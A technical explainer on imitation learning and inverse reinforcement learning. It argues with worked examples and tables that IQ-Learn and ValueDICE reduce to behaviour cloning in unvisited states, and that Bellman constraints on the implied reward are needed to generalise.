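# Why Bellman constraints matter for generalisation in inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations

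## Background: learning from demonstrations, Q-functions and the Bellman equation

Imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert, without a reward signal that marks behaviour as good or bad. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch that looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Engineers use these methods for robots and autonomous navigation. Language-model developers use distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) count this as imitation learning too in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Economists separately developed much the same mathematics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of people's choices over time and a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning use identical equations.

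Demonstrations cover only some of the states an agent can reach. Many imitation methods learn a Q-function, which scores each action in each state, including states the expert never visited. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning Provably Free of Compounding Errors*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that IQ-Learn, a widely used method, lowers the scores of all actions alike in states outside the demonstrations. They address this with a Bellman constraint, which ties the scores in one state to the scores in the states that follow it, so that high scores can spread from demonstrated states to unvisited ones.

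### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent that acts over time. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' next. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

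The return is the total reward over an episode. An episode may last a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, in which case policies and values can differ from step to step. In the other common set-up, the episode runs forever, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

Our example is a small decision process from *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022). It has two good states, G1 and G2, a bad state B, and a horizon of two steps. Episodes start in G1 or G2 with probability ½ each. In a good state, the agent can advance or stumble. Advancing earns a reward of 1 and leads to G1 or G2 with equal probability. Stumbling earns nothing and leads to B, where the agent stays and earns nothing whatever it does. The design imitates simulated walking robots, where one wrong movement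 can cause a fall that ends the run.

### Q-functions and the Bellman equation

The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, or acting optimally. For an agent that acts optimally, the state value V(s) is the maximum of Q(s,a) over the actions. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

Here E is the average over the next state s'. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

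With a fixed horizon, one can solve the equation backwards from the last step. In the example, γ is 1. At step 2 only the immediate reward counts, so in a good state advancing has a Q-value of 1 and stumbling has a Q-value of 0. At step 1, advancing earns 1 and leads to a state worth another 1, so its Q-value is 2. Stumbling earns 0 and leads to B, which is worth 0, so its Q-value is 0. The action gap is the Q-value of the expert's action minus that of the best other action in the same state. It is therefore 2 at the first step and 1 at the second.

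Many inverse methods use an entropy-regularised or "soft" version, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, set out the standard result: the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), and the maximum in the state value gives way to a log-sum-exp,

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),

where the sum runs over the actions. As Kang shows, this soft value is never below the maximum and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.69 for two actions. The example then has these values:

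| Step and state | Q, advance (hard / soft) | Q, stumble (hard / soft) | V (hard / soft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, G1 or G2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1.31 |
| Step 2, B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.69 |
| Step 1, G1 or G2 | 2 / 2.31 | 0 / 0.69 | 2 / 2.49 |

The soft policy advances with probability 0.83 at step 1 and 0.73 at step 2. Under this policy, the difference between two actions' Q-values in a state equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so actions with equal Q-values are equally likely.

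An infinite process has no last step to work backwards from, so one starts with any guess at Q and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so for a given reward exactly one bounded Q-function satisfies the equation.

The Bellman equation can also be solved for the reward. Given a Q-function and the transition probabilities, the implied reward Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] is the only reward under which that Q-function satisfies the equation. Suppose a learner's Q-function matches the hard values in the table, except that it scores both actions 0 in G2 at step 1. The implied reward there is 0 − 1 = −1 for advancing and 0 − 0 = 0 for stumbling, so scoring the actions equally implies a penalty for advancing. A Bellman constraint requires the implied reward to stay within a restricted set at every state and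 action, including unvisited ones.

### Occupancy

The occupancy of a policy is the distribution over state-action pairs that the policy produces. With a fixed horizon, each step h has its own distribution, d_h(s,a), and the expected return is the sum of occupancy times reward over all steps and state-action pairs.

Not every distribution can be an occupancy, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. The Bellman flow condition expresses this. For a fixed horizon it reads

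d_{h+1}(s) = Σ P(s|s',a') d_h(s',a'),

with the sum over all state-action pairs at the previous step and d_{h+1}(s) standing for the total over actions in s. In the discounted case a single distribution ρ covers all times, and the condition, which *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives in an equivalent form, becomes

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a'),

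where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on an older theorem that any non-negative solution of these flow equations is the occupancy of exactly one policy. One recovers the policy by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total over actions in s. Matching an expert's occupancy exactly therefore means acting as the expert does wherever the expert goes.

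Half the episodes start in G2, so a learner that stumbles there at step 1 but otherwise always advances is in B at step 2 with probability ½, and in G1 and G2 with probability ¼ each. It earns 0.5 on average at each step, for an expected return of 1, while an expert who always advances earns 2. The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learner's, which is 1 in this example.

The flow condition uses the transition probabilities to propagate occupancy forward from the starting states, and the Bellman equation uses the same probabilities to propagate value backward from later states to earlier ones.

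### What the expert data contain

Expert data are trajectories, which are sequences of the states the expert visited and the actions the expert took. The problem is "inverse" because the trajectories contain no rewards. Theorists often assume a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

Suppose the expert in the example always advances and leaves two recordings, one that goes from G1 to G1 and one that goes from G1 to G2. A state is demonstrated if it occurs in the data, at the same time step where steps are counted, and unvisited otherwise. G2 is thus demonstrated at step 2 but unvisited at step 1, even though half of all episodes begin there. An unvisited state is absent from the recordings but not necessarily rare or dangerous. Unvisited states are also normal. In large environments, as Ho and Ermon point out, a finite sample leaves most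 state-action pairs with an estimated expert occupancy of exactly zero.

An offline learner has only the recorded demonstrations. Other learners also know the transition probabilities or can try out their own policies in the environment, still without seeing rewards, and some can ask the expert further questions.

### Three families of methods

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The learner fits a policy by maximum likelihood, as it would fit any classifier. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, places the method first among the foundational techniques of the field. It is simple and stable and needs no access to the environment, but its training criterion takes no account of the states an action leads to.

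Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Many rewards fit any given behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. The maximum-entropy version adds the entropy bonus described above and looks for a reward that is high for the expert and low for other policies. Older algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a full reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Garg and colleagues avoid this by learning a single Q-function, which determines both a policy and an implied reward.

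Adversarial imitation tries to match the expert's occupancy by training a policy against a discriminator. The discriminator, which serves as a learned reward, is trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy changes until the discriminator fails. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces this design to generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images. Ho and Ermon connect it to the inverse approach by proving that finding a regularised reward and then optimising a policy for it is the same as bringing the policy's occupancy close to the expert's. Adversarial training is unstable because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other, which is why researchers are interested in methods that learn only a Q-function.

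### Compounding errors

A cloned policy is trained on states the expert visited, but once deployed it faces the states its own actions lead to. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes the resulting problem of compounding errors, in which a policy with a small training error strays into a state outside the demonstrations, makes a larger error there, and moves on to further unseen states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the worst case at T²ε expected mistakes over T steps, for a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's states. With continuous actions, as in robot control, the growth can be exponential, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

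*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small processes to distinguish two kinds of damage. In CLIFF, a single mistake drops the learner into a state it can never leave, where it keeps incurring loss whatever it does. In LOOP, the learner enters a state without demonstrations and may keep choosing wrongly there for the rest of the episode. Better choices in that unvisited state would help in LOOP, whereas in CLIFF only better choices before the fall can help.

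The losses can be severe. Xu, Li and colleagues trained policies on one expert trajectory for Hopper, a simulated jumping robot. On average, the cloned policy's return was about 3 points below the expert's over 100 steps and 2,543 points below it over 1,000 steps. They then ran a larger version of the example above, with 19 good states, one bad state and 1,000 steps. A single trajectory demonstrates only one good state at each step, so the cloned policy had no expert action to copy in almost every state, and it lost 998.87 of the 1,000 points available. An adversarial learner trained on the same trajectory, with no more expert actions to copy, lost 0.71. The example suits adversarial imitation unusually well because every wrong action leads straight to a state the expert never enters. The theory behind the result also assumes known transition probabilities.

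One remedy is to collect the missing actions. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. Roboticists still use variants of it, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) applies one to test whether compounding errors explain why robots often do better when they carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation. But DAgger needs an expert who is available during training, and many applications have only a fixed set of recordings.

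A learner without such an expert does not know directly what the expert would do in a state missing from the data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this ignorance to construct processes in which an offline learner cannot avoid compounding errors. Knowledge of the environment might make up for some of this ignorance. The plain-language summary of the conference version of *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning Provably Free of Compounding Errors* suggests judging an action in an unfamiliar state by whether it leads towards places where the expert went. In G2 at step 1, that test favours advancing. But the learner acts on its Q-values, and the data contain no expert action for that state and step, so something else in the training would have to make one action score above another.

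## Why likelihood and unconstrained Q-objectives say nothing about unvisited states

Behaviour cloning is the easiest place to start, because its solution has a formula. Suppose the learner keeps a separate entry for each state and makes no assumption that similar states call for similar actions. Theorists call this the tabular setting. Let n(s,a) be the number of times the expert takes action a in state s in the recordings, and n(s) the number of times state s occurs at all. Maximum likelihood picks the policy with the largest value of

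Σ n(s,a) log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each state has its own part of this sum, so the learner can solve for one state at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, give the solution as

π(a|s) = n(s,a)/n(s) if n(s) > 0, and 1/|A| otherwise,

where |A| is the number of actions. In a demonstrated state, the policy copies the expert's frequencies. In an unvisited state, every count is zero, so that state's part of the sum is zero whatever the policy does there. Any probabilities at all would be a maximum-likelihood solution, and the uniform 1/|A| is only a convention.

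In the two-step example, the recordings go from G1 to G1 and from G1 to G2. The cloned policy therefore advances from G1 at step 1 and from both good states at step 2, but the recordings don't show what to do in G2 at step 1. If the policy advances there with probability p, its imitation gap is 1 − p, because half of all episodes start in G2 and stumbling there loses two points. The gap is 0.5 under the uniform convention, 0 if the policy always advances there, and 1 if it never does. All three policies assign the same likelihood to the recordings.

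A learner can also clone the expert by fitting a Q-function. Under the soft policy, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so maximum likelihood raises the Q-value of the expert's action in each demonstrated state relative to V(s), the log-sum-exp of all Q-values in that state. This objective doesn't use the transition probabilities. *SQIL* (2019), which proposes an imitation method based on sparse rewards, points out that a Q-function trained this way may have arbitrary values in states outside the demonstrations.

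### How IQ-Learn arrives at its objective

Garg and colleagues designed IQ-Learn to use information about the environment that cloning ignores. Their starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which one can write as

max over r, min over π of E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

Here E_expert and E_π are averages over the expert's and the learner's occupancy, H(π) is the entropy bonus, and ψ(r) is a penalty on the reward.

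Garg and colleagues replace the reward with the one implied by a Q-function, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. They call this map from Q-functions to rewards the inverse soft Bellman operator. They also eliminate the policy, because for any given Q-function the soft policy solves the minimisation over π. For that policy, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s), so the learner's average reward plus its entropy bonus equals the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the learner's occupancy.

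This average collapses to a single term. The discounted occupancy gives time t a weight of (1−γ)γ^t, so along any trajectory the total is

(1−γ)[V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + …] = (1−γ)V(s₀).

The sum telescopes because every value after the starting state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Multiplying the Bellman flow condition by V(s) and summing over states gives the same result, which holds for any function V and any policy.

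The penalty remains. Garg and colleagues choose one that averages over the expert's state-action pairs, ψ(r) = E_expert[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function. Subtracting it from E_expert[r] leaves E_expert[φ(r)], and the whole problem becomes the maximisation of

J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1−γ)E[V(s₀)].

If φ(x) = x, there is no penalty. In their online experiments, Garg and colleagues use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which penalises large implied rewards and corresponds to the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of distance between two occupancies.

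The adversarial game reduces to maximising one concave function. This objective also contains the successor values E[V(s')], so it appears to reflect where actions lead.

### The reduction to behaviour cloning

With φ equal to the identity, the objective is

E_expert[Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]] − (1−γ)E[V(s₀)].

The telescoping identity holds for any policy, including the expert's. It therefore allows one to replace (1−γ)E[V(s₀)] by the average of V(s) − γE[V(s')] over the expert's occupancy. The successor values then cancel:

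J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_expert[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the soft policy for Q. This is the objective of behaviour cloning. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives this derivation and rewrites the result as a constant minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learner's action probabilities are from the expert's. That average covers only states the expert visits. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove the same equality for language models without discounting, where cloning goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. They read it as good news, since it means that ordinary fine-tuning also learns an implicit reward for each word fragment.

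Kang adds that the unpenalised objective does not even fix the level of the scores in a state. Adding any function c(s) to the scores of all actions in each state s changes the average implied reward over the expert's occupancy by (1−γ)E[c(s₀)], but the start term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the objective stays the same. For instance, one could add 100 to every score in B, the bad state of the example, without changing the objective. Because these levels are arbitrary, a learner cannot use the Q-function to tell whether an action leads to a good state.

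The penalty does affect the levels, though Kang describes its choice as a preference built into the penalty rather than something learned from the data. It is natural to ask whether the penalty also breaks the equivalence with cloning. For a stochastic expert it can, because a very unlikely action may require a large implied reward somewhere, and the learner then trades likelihood against the size of that reward. For a deterministic expert with complete recordings, the best solution stays the same. Offline, the χ² version maximises

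E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − (1/4α) E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])²].

Neither part of the objective can rise above zero. If the expert's action has a Q-value of 0 in every demonstrated state and the Q-values of all other actions tend to minus infinity, the probability of the expert's action approaches 1. V(s) and the implied reward on the recorded pairs then approach 0, and both parts approach their upper limit. The penalised learner therefore ends up with the cloned policy in demonstrated states.

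Garg and colleagues remark that their offline objective resembles regularised behaviour cloning. They add that their method differs online, where the learner can act in the environment and the simplification behind the offline objective does not apply. The disagreement with later work is about this online case.

### What the objective contains for an unvisited state

The objective uses the score of an individual action, Q(s,a), only inside φ, and only for state-action pairs in the recordings. Everywhere else, the Q-function enters through the value of a successor or starting state. The scores at an unvisited state can therefore affect the objective only through V(s), their log-sum-exp, which stays the same if the actions swap scores.

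The two-step example is small enough to write out in full. With a fixed horizon there is no discounting, and a subscript shows the step. The learner knows that episodes start in G1 or G2 with equal probability, but both recordings start in G1. With φ the identity, collecting terms gives

J(Q) = L(Q) + ½V₁(G1) − ½V₁(G2),

where L(Q) is the average log-likelihood of the actions in a recording. The scores for G2 at step 1 occur only in the last term. B does not occur at all, since the expert never went there. The table compares four ways of scoring the actions in G2 at step 1, for a learner that always advances from the demonstrated states.

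| Scores in G2 (advance, stumble) | V₁(G2) | Contribution to the objective | Chance of advancing | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2.13 | −1.06 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0, 2 | 2.13 | −1.06 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 1.69 | −0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −5, −5 | −4.31 | +2.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The right preference and the wrong one contribute the same amount to the objective. A tie with the same average score does better than either, because the log-sum-exp of a set of numbers with a given average is smallest when they are all equal. Lowering both scores together improves the objective further, without limit. The χ² penalty does not prevent this, since it applies only to implied rewards on recorded pairs, and V₁(G2) appears in none of them. If the learner imposes a lower bound on its Q-values, the best solution sets every action in G2 to that bound, so the actions tie.

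Gradient training moves the scores towards the same tie even from a good starting point. The derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a) is the probability of action a under the soft policy, so each step lowers the more likely action's score by more. With scores of 2 for advancing and 0 for stumbling, the score for advancing falls about seven times as fast. If a random initialisation favoured the expert's action in G2, training would erase that advantage. Only a state that is neither a possible start nor a successor of a recorded pair keeps its initial scores.

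The χ²-divergence divides the squared difference between the learner's and expert's occupancies by the expert's occupancy, so it is infinite if the learner enters a state where the estimate of the expert's occupancy is zero. That estimate is zero in G2, where half of all episodes start whatever the learner does. The divergence from the two recordings is therefore infinite for every policy, and minimising it gives the learner no basis for choosing among them.

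Non-expert actions in demonstrated states raise a similar problem. Their scores also enter the objective only through V(s), so it separates the expert's action from the others but does not rank the others. With more than two actions, a harmless detour and a fatal step would receive the same score.

### Why practice in the environment does not help

IQ-Learn's online version replaces the start term with an average of V(s) − γV(s') over stored transitions, half from the learner's own episodes and half from the expert. The replacement is valid because the expected value of V(s) − γV(s') telescopes to the start term under any policy's occupancy. Garg and colleagues found that it made training more stable, since the learner otherwise adjusts values mainly in the starting states and overfits there.

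Suppose the online learner in the example runs two episodes that both start in G2. In one it stumbles and ends up in B. The two transitions enter the objective as

−[V₁(G2) − V₂(B)] − V₂(B) = −V₁(G2).

In the other episode it advances to G1, and the same calculation gives −V₁(G2). The learner's data now include both stumbling to the bad state and advancing to a good one, but the two episodes have the same effect on its training objective. The action taken in G2 determined which successor's value entered the sum. That value cancelled, and the sum never included the score of the action itself. Training on small random batches makes the cancellation inexact in any one update, but it doesn't add a term that refers to an individual action.

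Garg and colleagues are therefore right that their offline simplification fails online. In the example, the online objective differs from the log-likelihood by ½V₁(G1) − ½V₁(G2). But this difference contains only state values, which do not distinguish between actions.

Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that IQ-Learn reduces to behaviour cloning even though it interacts with the environment online. They trace this to the way IQ-Learn lowers Q-values uniformly outside the demonstrations. They also prove a lower bound on IQ-Learn's imitation gap that grows with the square of the horizon. Their own method, Dual Q-DM, adds the Bellman constraint.

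The expected loss can grow with the square of the horizon, as a rough calculation shows. In a longer version of the example, suppose the learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of being in a good state that the recordings missed. Two actions are tied there, so it picks the one that leads to a fall half the time, and the chance of a fall is 1 in 2,000 per step. A fall loses all the remaining reward, which on average is half the horizon. The expected loss is therefore about 2.5 points over 100 steps and about 10 over 200, because doubling the horizon doubles both the number of chances to fall and the average loss from each fall. Quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the learner cannot lose more than the whole return.

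A bound like this was already known for offline learners. Li, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any offline algorithm, there is some process in which the gap grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), until it reaches the maximum possible return. Behaviour cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so no offline method can do much better in the worst case. An online learner can find out where its actions lead, but IQ-Learn's gap still grows quadratically because its objective does not use this information.

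The argument above applies to Q-functions with a separate entry for each state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on G1 also changes the scores in G2. If the network represents the two states similarly, the learned policy may well advance in both. This generalisation can make IQ-Learn work in practice, but it depends on the network and on how the states are described. A cloned policy that uses the same network has the same advantage.

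### ValueDICE, an adversarial relative

IQ-Learn is not the only method to use the telescoping trick. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2020), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used it in ValueDICE, which keeps the adversarial game between a policy and a second function. The method tries to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's occupancy to the expert's. A standard identity turns this into the problem

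max over π, min over x of log E_expert[exp x(s,a)] − E_π[x(s,a)].

The function x acts as a reward with its sign reversed. At the solution it equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's occupancy to the expert's, so it is high where the learner goes more often than the expert. In this form the method needs fresh samples from the learner's policy to estimate E_π[x].

Kostrikov and colleagues substitute x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')], where ν is a new function and the next action a' comes from the learner's policy. The explicit reward disappears, and the learner's average telescopes to (1−γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)]. What remains is

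max over π, min over ν of log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')])] − (1−γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

The objective now depends on the policy only through the actions it would choose in successor states and starting states. A learner can therefore estimate the objective from expert data alone, so ValueDICE can run offline, unlike earlier adversarial methods. However, it must solve a max–min problem, which brings the usual instability of adversarial training. Arenz and Neumann note in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that convergence proofs for such problems cover only small policy updates.

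In the published experiments, offline ValueDICE beat behaviour cloning on simulated robots. Li and colleagues set out to explain this result, which was puzzling given the worst-case theorem. They point out that the offline objective involves only states the expert visited, so it gives the policy no guidance elsewhere. They support this with two theorems about the tabular setting. With a discount factor of 0, the cloned policy is one of the optimal solutions of ValueDICE's objective. With one expert trajectory, it is the only optimal solution for a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancies over a fixed horizon.

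Neither theorem covers ValueDICE as people use it, with a discount factor near 1. Li and colleagues call that case technically challenging and say only that they expect the reduction to behaviour cloning to hold there. Their theorem about absolute differences also assumes that the policy is uniform in unvisited states, so it shows that cloning is best in the demonstrated states but not that a uniform policy is best elsewhere. A fair summary is that ValueDICE can reduce to behaviour cloning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues had earlier argued that the two methods should have similar imitation gaps, but Li and colleagues note that this argument mainly concerns unlimited data.

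The experiments make the reduction more convincing. Li and colleagues reproduced the original comparison with one complete expert trajectory per task and five random seeds, and ValueDICE again came out ahead. They then changed one thing at a time:

- **Discounting.** They lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0. ValueDICE then takes no account of what follows an action, yet it could still outperform plain cloning.
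- **ValueDICE's regularisation.** The original code includes orthogonal regularisation, a penalty on the network's weights that comes from research on image generation. Without it, ValueDICE performed poorly.
- **Cloning's regularisation.** Plain cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is typical of overfitting. A small amount of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, brought it level with ValueDICE and close to the expert.

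So the advantage seems to have come from regularisation rather than from matching occupancies. Kang goes further and attributes the gains entirely to differences in architecture and regularisation. Li and colleagues are more cautious, and say their results do not imply that ValueDICE is weaker than cloning or lacks algorithmic insight.

Cloning from a single trajectory comes close to the expert here, although other researchers have reported failures. Li and colleagues attribute this to these simulated robots moving almost deterministically and starting from a narrow range of positions. A policy that copies a complete trajectory hardly ever leaves it, so its choice of action in unvisited states seldom matters. Earlier comparisons, including Ho and Ermon's, used subsampled trajectories, which keep only scattered moments of each recording. A learner that follows the expert's path then constantly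 encounters unvisited states.

Li and colleagues also tested this condition while letting the learners interact with the environment. They used ten expert trajectories with a subsampling rate of 20, which keeps about 5% of the expert's steps. They compared ValueDICE with discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), an adversarial method that trains an explicit discriminator and can reuse old experience. With one complete trajectory, ValueDICE had learned about equally well with and without interaction, as expected of a method that was in effect cloning. With the subsampled trajectories, it failed, while DAC still worked.

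The failure resembles IQ-Learn's but probably has a different cause. When ValueDICE runs online, it mixes stored transitions into the exponential average, so its objective does include the values of particular actions outside the demonstrations. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimisation. DAC computes its training targets from a target network, a slowly changing copy of its value function. ValueDICE doesn't use one, and this kind of training can diverge without it. Later methods in the same family mostly train offline and add recordings from weaker policies, but *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* still lists strict coverage assumptions among their limitations.

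## When Bellman consistency restricts a Q-function and when it holds trivially

IQ-Learn's Q-function satisfies a soft Bellman equation in every state for the reward it implies, but that reward need not be the one the expert was pursuing. Satisfying the equation therefore need not carry information from demonstrated states to unvisited ones. Kang refers to the implied reward when writing that the Q-function satisfies the equation by construction, while *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) refers to the expert's reward when it warns that the equation may not hold.

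### The inverse Bellman operator

For a fixed policy π, the soft value of a state is

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)],

with the sum over actions. With this value, the inverse soft Bellman operator gives the implied reward:

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')].

Garg and colleagues prove a one-to-one correspondence between Q-functions and rewards. *RIZE* (2025), a more recent imitation paper, relies on the same correspondence. Garg and colleagues also extend it to the case where the policy is the soft policy of Q itself, as in IQ-Learn.

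If any reward is allowed, then, the Bellman equation rules out no Q-function at all. It only translates one list of numbers into another of the same length. The two-step example shows this for G2 at step 1. Suppose the step-2 values are the correct soft ones, so that advancing leads to a state worth 1.31 and stumbling to one worth 0.69. The implied rewards are then:

| Scores in G2 (advance, stumble) | Implied rewards (advance, stumble) |
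|---|---|
| 2.31, 0.69 (correct) | 1, 0 |
| 0, 2 | −1.31, 1.31 |
| 1, 1 | −0.31, 0.31 |
| −5, −5 | −6.31, −5.69 |

Every row satisfies the Bellman equation. In both ties, advancing earns 0.62 less than stumbling, which exactly cancels the advantage of the better successor.

Matching the expert's occupancy does not supply the missing restriction on the Q-function. For a given reward, Kang averages the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation over a policy's occupancy. The sum telescopes, leaving only the starting value and the average reward. Matching occupancies can therefore constrain this one average, but the differences in individual states may still be large if they cancel.

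### Potential shaping

Some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the expert's policy in every state. For example, a process might have two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. The expert stays with probability 0.8 when in X and moves with probability 0.8 when in Y.

One reward always explains such behaviour, as van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, point out. It is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action. Under this reward, a Q-function equal to the reward has a soft value of log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0 in both states. The Bellman equation holds, and the future contributes nothing. Now add 10 to both scores in Y:

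| State and action | Expert's probability | Q and reward, both log π | Q after the shift | Implied reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| X, move to Y | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Y, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 | −0.61 |
| Y, move to X | 0.8 | −0.22 | 9.78 | 9.78 |

The soft policy is the same as before, because both actions in Y gained equally. The implied reward is very different. In general, adding a function Φ(s) to the scores changes the reward to

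r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')].

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Kang cites a theorem by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that two rewards produce the same soft policy everywhere if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

As Kang points out for IQ-Learn, only the penalty determines which of these two Q-functions is learned, and the result does not identify the expert's reward. The difference still matters in unvisited states. Suppose a third state, Z, is missing from the data, and one of its actions leads to X and the other to Y. If both actions earn the same reward, the original Q-function gives them equal values, while the shifted one values the action leading to Y more by 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both Q-functions fit the demonstrations equally well. Ranking actions in Z by their successors therefore requires a restriction that also fixes the levels of the Q-values in X and Y.

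Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated jumping robot. This is encouraging, but correlation ignores differences in level and scale. They also acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in another environment.

### What each restriction does in an unvisited state

Because Q(s,a) equals the implied reward plus γE[V(s')], any limit on the reward also limits Q(s,a). The next table shows several such limits applied to G2 at step 1, again with the correct step-2 values.

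| Restriction on the implied reward | Score for advancing | Score for stumbling |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a penalty on expert pairs only | Any | Any |
| Between 0 and 1 at every pair | 1.31 to 2.31 | 0.69 to 1.69 |
| Squared penalty on expert and learner pairs | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Fixed at 0 outside the demonstrations | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| The same for both actions | 0.62 above stumbling | Any |
| Known to be 0 for stumbling | Any | 0.69 |

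With a bound at every pair, the two ranges overlap, so the bound alone does not rank the actions. But IQ-Learn's objective lowers V₁(G2), and the bound now gives each score its own floor. The floor for advancing is 0.62 higher because advancing leads to a better state. At these floors, the soft policy advances with probability 0.65 instead of 0.5. A bound also limits shaping. In the X and Y example, a range from −2 to 2 allows the original reward but excludes the shifted one.

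In Garg and colleagues' framework, bounding the reward corresponds to minimising the total variation distance between the two occupancies, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Limiting how quickly the reward changes between similar pairs corresponds to minimising the Wasserstein-1 distance. This limit ties the reward at an unvisited pair to the rewards at nearby demonstrated pairs, so its effect depends on how one measures similarity. In their experiments, they used the Wasserstein-1 distance and the χ²-divergence, which they found more effective than total variation.

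IQ-Learn's χ² penalty on squared rewards covers only the expert's pairs, so it leaves the rewards in unvisited states free. *LS-IQ* (2023), which takes its cue from IQ-Learn's practical implementation, averages the penalty over a mixture of expert and learner data instead. Consider one pair with expert occupancy ρ_E and learner occupancy ρ. With equal weights in the mixture and a penalty strength c, the pair contributes

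(ρ_E − ρ)r − (c/2)(ρ_E + ρ)r²,

which is largest when r = (ρ_E − ρ) / (c(ρ_E + ρ)). This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. It equals −1/c wherever only the learner goes, which for c = 1 gives the scores in the table. The penalty thus acts much like a bound, but only at pairs that the expert or the learner visits.

Another option is to fix the reward in advance. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to demonstrated state-action pairs and 0 to all others. The Bellman equation then determines every score, and an action in an unvisited state scores higher if it leads back to the demonstrations. However, because this reward is not fitted to the expert, the expert's behaviour may not be optimal under it. For example, an agent that can return to the start of a demonstrated segment may get more reward by repeating that segment than by finishing the task. LS-IQ combines the two ideas by using fixed reward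 targets for the learner's own samples.

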